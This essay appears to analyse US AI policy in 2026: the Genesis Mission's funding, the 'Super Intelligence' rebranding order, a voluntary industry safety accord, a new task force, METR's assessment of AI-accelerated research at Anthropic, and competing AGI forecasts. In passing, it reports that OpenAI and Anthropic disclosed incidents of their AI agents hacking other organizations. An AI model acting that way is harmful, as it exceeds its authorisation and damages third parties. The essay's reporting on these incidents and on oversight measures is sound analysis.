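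The two figures can be reconciled if AI speeds up only part of a project. Suppose AI can do half the work of a 100-day project a hundred times faster, but the other half, such as growing samples and waiting for time on an instrument, takes as long as before. The project then takes 50.5 days, so it goes about twice as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would only cut it to 50 days. Doubling could therefore be a sensible goal even if powerful AI came early, so the goal is weak evidence of what officials expect. Gil's description of the mission as a "decade-long endeavor", in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, is somewhat better evidence that he isn't planning around AGI in 2027.

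The mission has a reason for urgency that involves neither AGI nor China. If productivity rose steadily toward double in 2035, a program that started a year late would have raised it to only 1.87 times its starting level by then. On $1 trillion of research, that 0.13 shortfall would be worth about $130 billion in that year alone. The estimate depends on the doubling goal, which the department announced without a calculation to support it. Unlike losing a race for a decisive weapon, starting a year late would only delay the country's discoveries by a year.

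Parts of the mission could help a later AGI project. Trump mentioned faster AI development as well as wider use, and wanted computers capable of training large models. If a government decided in 2028 to pursue AGI, it would already have contracts with AI companies, rules for vetting researchers and some secure computing, so it might need less than the 18 months of set-up time assumed in the earlier example. This would be a fair reason for someone unsure when AGI could be built to support the mission, but Trump did not give it in his order.

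### Three hundred small projects

The order came with no new money, as McKenzie (2025) noted the next day in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*. Scientific American added that federal agencies had been making massive cuts to research grants. But in December 2025, the department announced $320 million for AI projects in science, mostly at national laboratories, according to Zhang (2025) in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*.

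In March 2026, the Department of Energy invited researchers to apply for a further $293 million. It received more than 5,000 proposals, which Gil told Axios was the department's record by a wide margin (Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026)). In July, the department chose 278 of them, or about one in 18. Universities lead 168 of the selected projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four (Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026)). Selection did not guarantee funding, since the department could still cancel during negotiations.

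If the 278 projects shared the whole $293 million, they would get about $1 million each. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* mentions others on space weather, nuclear waste and particle accelerators. In October, the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million and six smaller projects, and put the first year's total at 297. Spreading money this widely is a reasonable way to find out where AI helps scientists.

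The sums that officials quote for the whole mission are larger, but they measure different things.

| Source of support | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Commitments to the mission |
| Companies and other partners | $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models and other help |
| Partnership with Japan | $1 billion | An agreement to share information |
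| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | $467.8 million | A ceiling for mission work in three Energy Department offices |

Even if the agencies spend their $5 billion in one year, that is only about 4 percent of the $122 billion needed to match the Manhattan Project's peak spending, and the Senate's figure is less than half of 1 percent. The companies' contribution is hard to compare with cash because a company may value free use of its models at the price it charges customers, which can be well above the cost of providing it.

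McKenzie reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called the mission the "largest marshaling of the federal government's scientific apparatus since the Apollo Project". He may be right if he meant people and laboratories. The department planned to draw on about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. Most of them already worked there, whereas the Manhattan Project had to recruit most of its workforce.

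Gil told FedScoop that the mission was "limited by funding," and he has asked Congress for larger research budgets and a law to make the mission permanent. But both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027. In late November 2026, the department was still operating at the previous year's funding level, under a stopgap law due to expire on December 11.

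A program without its own budget may take money from other research. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting funds this way. *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission* (2026) gives him some support, reporting that funding for the department's Office of Science reached $8.4 billion in 2026. But individual fields can lose funding even when the total is large. Settling the question would require knowing which grants the office would have made without the mission.

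Trump had ordered the department to draw up standard agreements for sharing data and models with outside partners, so the Hamiltonian Journal overstated its criticism of the mission's scope when it said the mission had no mechanism for bringing in the leading AI companies. The mission's consortium grew from about 40 organizations in July 2026 to about 70 in November. The partners supply computing and existing models for scientists to use, but the companies among them still decide for themselves what to build next.

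## The White House turn to "Super Intelligence", autumn 2026

On September 29, 2026, a few hours after lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives, President Trump told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The same day, he and six of the executives announced a voluntary safety accord, and on October 4 he created a task force to coordinate policy. Officials described these steps as part of a race but did not say when it would end.

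### One name for three things

The new name applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to laws, and agencies can leave older documents as they are. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the order's full text, reports that the change was meant to improve AI's public image. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI, and 73 percent said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

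Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) and Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out the week before the order that the term was already in use.

Trump's order defines "Super Intelligence" using the definition of AI already in federal law, which covers machine-based systems, including spam filters, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people. In *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence' Force for AI Policy* (2026), STL.News therefore warned readers not to conclude that anyone had built a superhuman machine. But in the order's opening section, Trump reserves the term for something more advanced, writing that today's leading systems "increasingly represent" a new era as they improve. Both uses differ from the older technical meaning, a machine with superhuman intelligence, so the term now has three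 meanings.

| Meaning of "Super Intelligence" | When it arrives | What a race for it would be |
|---|---|---|
| AI as federal law defines it | Decades ago | A contest for customers and influence, with no finish |
| The best current systems, as they improve | Now, by degrees | A contest to stay ahead |
| AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task | Disputed | A contest to be first, if being first brings a decisive advantage |

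Only the third kind of race depends on a forecast. An official can defend the first two by pointing to products people already use, and a listener thinking of the third may take those products as evidence that superintelligence is close.

The government's website for the policy, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, carries the headline "America is in a race for Super Intelligence", and lower down it quotes Trump saying that the country is already the leader. The initiatives include faster permits for data centers, exports of American technology and a competition for schoolchildren. The site also claims that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the rewards. The 2025 AI Action Plan made almost the same claim about the largest AI ecosystem, and there it was plainly about market share.

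The confusion also affects Congress. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). They wanted to ban one type of AI, but a ban on "Super Intelligence" as Trump defines it would cover all AI.

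Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition that reflected the capabilities described in the order's opening section, and to assess whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. The proposal was due on November 28. Trump did not require its publication, and there seems to have been no public sign of it by early December.

In October, Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. He later complained online that a Fox News host kept saying "artificial". The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports his claim that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. A binding rule would probably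 need a formal rulemaking process and could face a First Amendment challenge.

If the SEC adopted such a rule, an investor could no longer tell from the term whether a company was trying to build superintelligence or selling a chatbot.

### Six signatures

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

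*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and make sure the models don't break into other people's systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, then an outside auditor or evaluator does the same, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but nobody can enforce it in court. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the signatories as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves.

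These commitments would make sense whether superintelligence was two years away or thirty, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked other organizations. But the published commitments don't include a deadline for having the auditors in place. If powerful systems are only a year or two away, a company that takes 18 months to set up its audits could keep its promise and still have no auditors in place when those systems arrive.

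### A report in 120 days

The task force, which Trump named the Super Intelligence Force, is the closest thing to a new institution. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes Trump's announcement, which tasked it with ensuring that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It is not a research laboratory and has no regulatory powers of its own. The White House released few details, and press accounts of its charter don't mention a budget.

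The group's chair, Jay Clayton, is a lawyer who ran the SEC in Trump's first term and became director of national intelligence in August 2026. His vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. The group will consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

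Clayton has 120 days to report to Trump, which means by February 1, 2027, if counted from the announcement. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* on October 16 that the task force was starting work, so the report may be due in mid-February instead. The task force could also continue beyond 120 days or hand its work to an agency.

According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's charter covers risks to banks, energy, farming and the water supply, as well as civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The group will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. The listed subjects don't include when AGI or superintelligence might arrive.

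The Pentagon's steering committee, which Congress created in 2025, has to address that question in a report due at almost the same time, on January 31, 2027. The report must forecast the path toward AGI. One of Clayton's vice chairs, Emil Michael, is the Pentagon's head of research, so the two groups could easily share their work. If they don't, Trump could receive advice on managing "Super Intelligence" that doesn't take the Pentagon's forecast into account.

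The Justice Department has since set up a separate task force to work with Clayton's. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the new task force will coordinate investigations and prosecutions, including cases involving foreign governments. If it also helps stop the theft of American models, it could lengthen the US lead.

### First at what

Clayton gave The Wall Street Journal this reason for hurrying: "The risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*). He said coming second would increase both "identified, and unidentified" risks, particularly from adversaries, and that being first would help the government deal with them.

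A lead gives a country time to prepare its defenses, but Clayton didn't say what the United States must be first to achieve. If he meant superintelligence in the technical sense, his remark is a short version of the case for a national AGI project, which needs a date for superintelligence and a reason to think the winner's advantage would last. If he meant AI in general, the United States is already first, and the risk he described is the ordinary one of falling behind. His mention of unidentified risks doesn't strengthen his argument, because nobody can estimate their size and racing might have unidentified risks too.

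Officials' decisions about chips are better evidence of their expectations than their speeches are. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026. An H200 has roughly two-fifths the computing power of the newer B300, so if all of these chips were H200s, they would equal about 350,000 B300s. That is more than twice the highest estimate of Huawei's 2026 production in David Feith's testimony to Congress.

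None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Still, approving these sales would be very strange for anyone who expected the first superintelligence to appear within two or three years and its owner to dominate everyone else. The approvals make much more sense if the race is for the largest "ecosystem", because each American chip sold to a Chinese company is a sale that Huawei loses. Officials may disagree among themselves or may not have connected the two policies, but the approvals suggest that whoever made them was not planning around an early and decisive superintelligence.

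### The same forecast, with the opposite advice

Some company leaders said that a decisive period had begun, and they wanted to slow down. On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to help improve their successors. He called for outside evaluators working inside the companies, an agreement among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed to be paced and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

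Eighteen months earlier, Anthropic had told the White House that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026, and had asked for 50 gigawatts of new electric power. Amodei could change his emphasis without changing his forecast, because an early date leaves little time either to build power plants or to learn how to control the systems.

An example with invented numbers shows why a short timeline doesn't settle which policy is better. Suppose that AGI is 12 months away for American companies, and that the research needed to control it will take 24 months at any speed. If the companies halve their pace, AGI arrives in 24 months, just as the control research finishes. Whether China gets there first depends on how much it relies on following them:

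- If China stays on its present course, six and a half months behind the original American schedule, it reaches AGI in 18.5 months and wins by almost half a year.
- If China needs American models to learn from, it will slow down too. With the lag of about 13.5 months that ChinaTalk estimated for a China that couldn't follow, it reaches AGI in 25.5 months, and the United States still comes first by about six weeks.

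If AGI were ten years away, the control research would finish eight years before AGI arrived, so developers wouldn't need to slow down, and a crash program could wait too. A short timeline therefore makes both proposals urgent. The choice between them depends on how well China can make its own discoveries, how hard AGI is to control, and what the winner would gain.

A request to slow down is somewhat more credible than a sales pitch, since these executives earn more by releasing better models sooner. But their companies are ahead, and an industry agreement on pace could protect their lead from newer competitors.

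Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord gave Amodei part of what he had asked for. Its outside auditors resemble the evaluators he had proposed, though the published text does not require them to work inside the companies. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards but did not agree to limit the pace of progress.

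NDTV Profit's *Trump Names US Intelligence Chief Clayton As AI Czar* reports how the administration has answered the call for a slower pace. Trump has argued that heavy regulation would weaken the United States against China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considers some warnings about existential danger exaggerated and thinks companies should be mainly responsible for safety. This position is coherent if one expects AI to become a powerful tool that people can keep under control. A company that considers its next model too dangerous can also decline to train it without waiting for a law.

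However, companies find it hardest to restrain themselves when competition is close, because a company that stops alone loses customers to one that doesn't. If Katzke and Futerman are right that a system able to defeat a great power would also be very hard to control, officials can't easily treat second place as a catastrophe while dismissing the danger of losing control.

### The bomb as a model

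Rebecca Gibbons's essay on nuclear analogies appeared on the day of the order. She notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, nine months before Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the original. Wright's phrase implies that AI resembles the bomb in the ways that matter for policy, but Gibbons thinks the resemblance holds only in some respects.

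She finds the comparison useful as a warning about power in the hands of one person. A US president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. A missile does its damage within half an hour of the order, but a model does harm later, when other people misuse it. She quotes two other experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful, general and improvable capability to the public. She concludes that the government needs more space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is nearly the opposite of what people calling for a Manhattan Project usually want.

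Her concern about lone decision-makers also counts against a national AGI project, which could hand these decisions to a president who already controls nuclear weapons.

The best defense of the comparison is that it concerns how a government should act when it is unsure, and doesn't require AI to resemble a bomb. In 1941, American officials did not know whether an atomic bomb would work or how far Germany had got. They paid for the program because they might have lost the war without it, and that was reasonable even though Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb. Advanced chips are also like enriched uranium in that they are scarce and hard to make, so a government can count them and keep them from a rival.

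Those officials had a technical feasibility report, and Trump's advisers have not published an equivalent for AGI. In July 1941, a committee of British scientists known as MAUD reported that a uranium bomb was feasible. They estimated how much uranium it would need and how powerful it would be, and thought that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. The first test came about a year and a half after that, in July 1945. But other physicists could check the committee's reasoning, and officials could see from the date that a bomb might arrive in time to affect the war. A defender of "Manhattan Project 2" who wanted to follow the precedent closely would start by commissioning a similar report on AGI.

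### A new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. The new majorities take over in January 2027 and will be able to investigate the administration and control its spending. They will be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to pass a bill in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override Trump's veto.

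Democrats haven't agreed on who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI in the House, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee of both chambers, lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on December 1. Lau and colleagues note that Schumer hasn't given his view of a joint committee. Such a committee could hold hearings on when AGI might arrive and what the country should do about it, questions Congress has so far left to the Pentagon.

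More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Some members of both parties support putting tighter limits on chip sales in the annual defense bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

None of these proposals would have the government build AGI. The closest proposal of 2026 remains With Honor Action's request in March for a Pentagon study of running its own secure AGI project.

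Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that Clayton's task force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Politico reported that her revised FRONTIER Act would require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

The bill, as reported, wouldn't require legislators to agree on a forecast. If AI systems took over the research in 2027, the duties would apply then, and if they never did, companies would have little to report. The timing of the vote still matters, because the new Congress sits until January 2029, when Trump's term also ends. Altman and Anthropic both predicted in early 2025 that their versions of advanced AI would arrive before then, which would make this the last Congress able to write the rules beforehand.

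## How the assumed arrival dates stand in December 2026

None of the AGI dates behind these proposals has clearly passed, though the earliest is due within months. In the table, "untestable" means the proposal gives no date that could turn out to be wrong.

| Proposal | Date assumed | Capability | Whose forecast | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing, 1983 | 1986 to 1993 | Vision, speech and language for military machines | Researchers DARPA consulted | Missed |
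| Security commission, 2021 | Within a decade | Chinese leadership in AI, with no date for AGI | The commission | Open |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 2027 | AI that can do an AI researcher's job | His own | Open |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 2030 | Superintelligence | His own | Open |
| Draft order on military "Manhattan Projects", 2024 | None stated | Military technology | Nobody's | Untestable |
| Congressional commission, 2024 | None stated | AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds | Nobody's | Untestable |
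| Biden's data center order, 2025 | None stated for AGI | Data centers for the best models | Nobody's | Untestable |
| Stargate, 2025 | January 2029 | AI that does what very skilled people can do | Altman | Open |
| Stargate, 2025 | October 2027 at the latest | AGI | Son | Open |
| Anthropic's submission, 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "Powerful AI", at Nobel level in most disciplines | Anthropic | Open |
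| OpenAI's submission, 2025 | None stated | AGI | Nobody's | Untestable |
| *AGI Memo*, 2025 | None stated | AGI | Nobody's | Untestable |
| *America's Superintelligence Project*, 2025 | April 2026 | Automation of most software engineering | People in Silicon Valley | Met, if that means writing code |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | None stated | Technological dominance | Nobody's | Untestable |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Within a decade | Twice the research productivity | Energy Department | Open |
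| With Honor Action, 2026 | None stated | AI as good as experts in many domains | Nobody's | Untestable |
| "Super Intelligence" order, 2026 | Already here | AI as federal law defines it | Trump | Met on its own definition |

Most proposals from government bodies gave no date for AGI. Most of the people who did give one worked in the AI industry or had recently left it.

Anthropic's date, early 2027, is the earliest. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but called it unlikely to come true. It still looks unlikely, because powerful AI is supposed to work alone for days or weeks, and in October 2026 Anthropic's own researchers were still using AI mainly as an assistant.

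### Tasks too short for the models

The best-known measurements of progress toward that kind of independence come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

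The second figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. To find the 50 percent point, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it is running out of them. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, but by May it could report only that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks.

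The results also depend on how often the model has to succeed. At an 80 percent success rate, Opus 4.5 managed 49-minute tasks and Opus 4.6 managed 70-minute tasks. Task length therefore grew by a factor of 1.4 at 80 percent, compared with 2.4 at 50 percent. The 80 percent figure matters more to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

A different set of tasks, which models must answer without first writing out their reasoning, is also nearly too easy to measure further progress. *Think Fast*, a study based on data up to April 2026, forecast that models' time horizon on such tasks might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, estimates that Astra's is probably already 15 to 40 minutes.

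### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most of the early dates depend on AI taking over AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time, under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but gives no probability of meeting that date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as "making strong progress".

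Anthropic reported the same month that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

METR published outside evidence on November 5 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewing staff and studying results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the estimate from benchmark scores as 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent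 of the speed-up. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

This fits the slower of Aschenbrenner's two schedules, in which AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027. It also affects his date for AGI, which he tied to a gain of five orders of magnitude in effective compute over GPT-4. Suppose that progress ran at his trend of one order a year until October 2025 and has run faster since:

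| Pace since October 2025 | Where the figure comes from | Fifth order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | METR's lowest alternative analysis | September 2028 |
| 1.4 times | METR's result for all developers' models | January 2028 |
| 1.9 times | METR's main estimate | June 2027 |
| 2.8 times | Top of METR's interval | November 2026 |

The two lower figures come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Aschenbrenner's 2027 date is therefore more plausible than it was a year ago, if five orders of magnitude are enough to reach AGI. The last row gives reason for doubt, because its date has passed and people still direct Anthropic's research.

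Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. That is a fair reason, but the redactions leave Congress having to trust METR's judgment. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who complained that the report "is missing too much".

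METR also notes that the benchmarks cover work that is easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Staff estimated that the latest model made them 12 times as productive, but METR considers these estimates very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

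Ramez Naam's main objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that benchmarks are weak evidence of how well AI does ordinary work. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI handles far shorter tasks than the forecasts assume. The length of tasks that AI completes at OpenAI with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had projected. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published comparable figures.

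He and METR could both be right, since they studied different companies and different kinds of work. His evidence weighs heavily against AGI in 2027, because AGI has to handle messy jobs as well as tidy ones. It weighs less against automated AI research, much of which is writing code and running experiments that a computer can score. But choosing which experiments to run is harder to score, and if AI can't learn to choose well, the speed-up may level off.

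It is still unclear whether the speed-up can reinforce itself. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the visit and it isn't confident in the conclusion. According to McCandlish's summary of the findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

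Google may be seeing something similar. According to *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement), but he didn't say how fast it was progressing.

### Three years in three months

The METR report changed forecasts quickly. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, had been gradually moving its dates earlier. In April its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it. In August the group tried three methods, based on task lengths, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, and got similar dates from each.

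On September 30, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told a subcommittee that companies had about a 50 percent chance of automating AI research and development by the end of 2028. Six weeks later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030 until then.

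The size of the METR estimate surprised Lifland and Kokotajlo. Under even the most aggressive of their models in August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. They now think the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

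The forecasts give arrival dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most of the new ones use numbers from Anthropic, so they could share the same errors. They also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Mother Jones notes that the people raising the alarm belong to a small community, so when several of them revise their dates in the same month, the revisions are only partly independent evidence.

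The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Military readers saw the new date on November 19, when Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that superintelligence "may arrive as soon as next year". Anthropic had used the same loose wording in 2025.

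### Easier machines with later dates

Other forecasters give much later dates. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the AI Futures Project with a Forecasting Research Institute panel and with investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*. Benaich's report predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The forecasting site Metaculus has questions on two levels of general AI. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* describes an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers.

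| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually every cognitive task | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | Automated AI research and development | About 50% by the end of 2028 |
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
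| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI that beats the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
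| AI researchers, 2023 | Automation of every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the institute's experts gave a median 80 percent chance. If half of that probability falls by 2050, the chance of AGI by then is about 40 percent.

Forecast dates can depend heavily on definitions. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave answers 69 years apart to two similar questions, one about machines doing every task and one about machines doing every job. A machine that can do every task in a job could do the job, so much of that gap probably reflects the wording rather than a considered view about technology.

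But the gap between the AI Futures Project and the institute's panel must come mostly from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, above all about whether automated research will cause a sharp acceleration. Definitions don't explain it. The panel's AGI only has to beat the top tenth of experts in 90 percent of non-physical work, whereas the AI Futures Project's has to beat top experts at virtually everything. Apart from its limit on cost, the panel's definition is easier to meet, yet the panel's date is more than 20 years later. Some of the gap is due to timing, because the panel answered in April and May, before METR's report. Some may come from the AI Futures Project's assumption that nobody slows down.

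Definitions also matter less to someone who expects the acceleration, because the milestones fall close together if a superhuman AI researcher can develop the remaining capabilities within months. Otherwise, automating a laboratory and automating every office could be decades apart.

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had expected slightly faster progress. Todd suggests that events the leaders expected in six months took between six and 18. Applying the same ratio to Anthropic's March 2025 forecast, which put powerful AI about two years away, gives an arrival date between early 2027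 and early 2031. These results are a good reason to discount the panel's 2050 date, but accuracy over 18 months doesn't establish accuracy over 25 years.

### Starting in January 2027

If the new Congress funded a national AGI project in January 2027, and the project again took 18 months to set up and could then save 12 months, it would deliver nothing until July 2028. Starting in January 2027 instead of a year later would help only if AGI arrived between July 2028 and July 2030. Altman's date of January 2029 is within that window. The AI Futures Project's main dates are before it, and the panel's date of 2050 is long after it.

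The 2024 commission's case is stronger if AGI arrives early. If Congress had funded its program from October 2025 and AGI arrived at the end of 2027, the program could have saved about nine months. People with the shortest timelines therefore have some reason to think the commission was right to hurry, but little reason to revive its proposal now.

If AGI is coming in 2027 or 2028, the timely proposals are those that the government or companies can carry out in months, such as stopping the theft of models, appointing the outside auditors promised in the September accord, and getting the Pentagon's AGI forecast by January 31. Aschenbrenner's case for public control would also be timely, though his new institution would probably be late. Kokotajlo told the senators that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their compute for AI research and development, and suggested redirecting most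 of it to other uses, such as safety research and serving customers. That needs no new buildings, but it would have a major drawback if AGI were decades away, because AI would improve more slowly in the meantime.

Arrival dates around 2030 suit the expensive proposals best, because the government would have time to build the secure data center that the Harrises want, and Stargate's sites would open early enough to be used for creating AGI as well as running it.

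If the panel is right about 2050, a data center that opens in 2028 will need new chips about four times before AGI arrives. The Genesis Mission, faster permits and new power plants would still look sensible, but a crash program would not. Congress could reconsider a crash program in 2035 without losing much.

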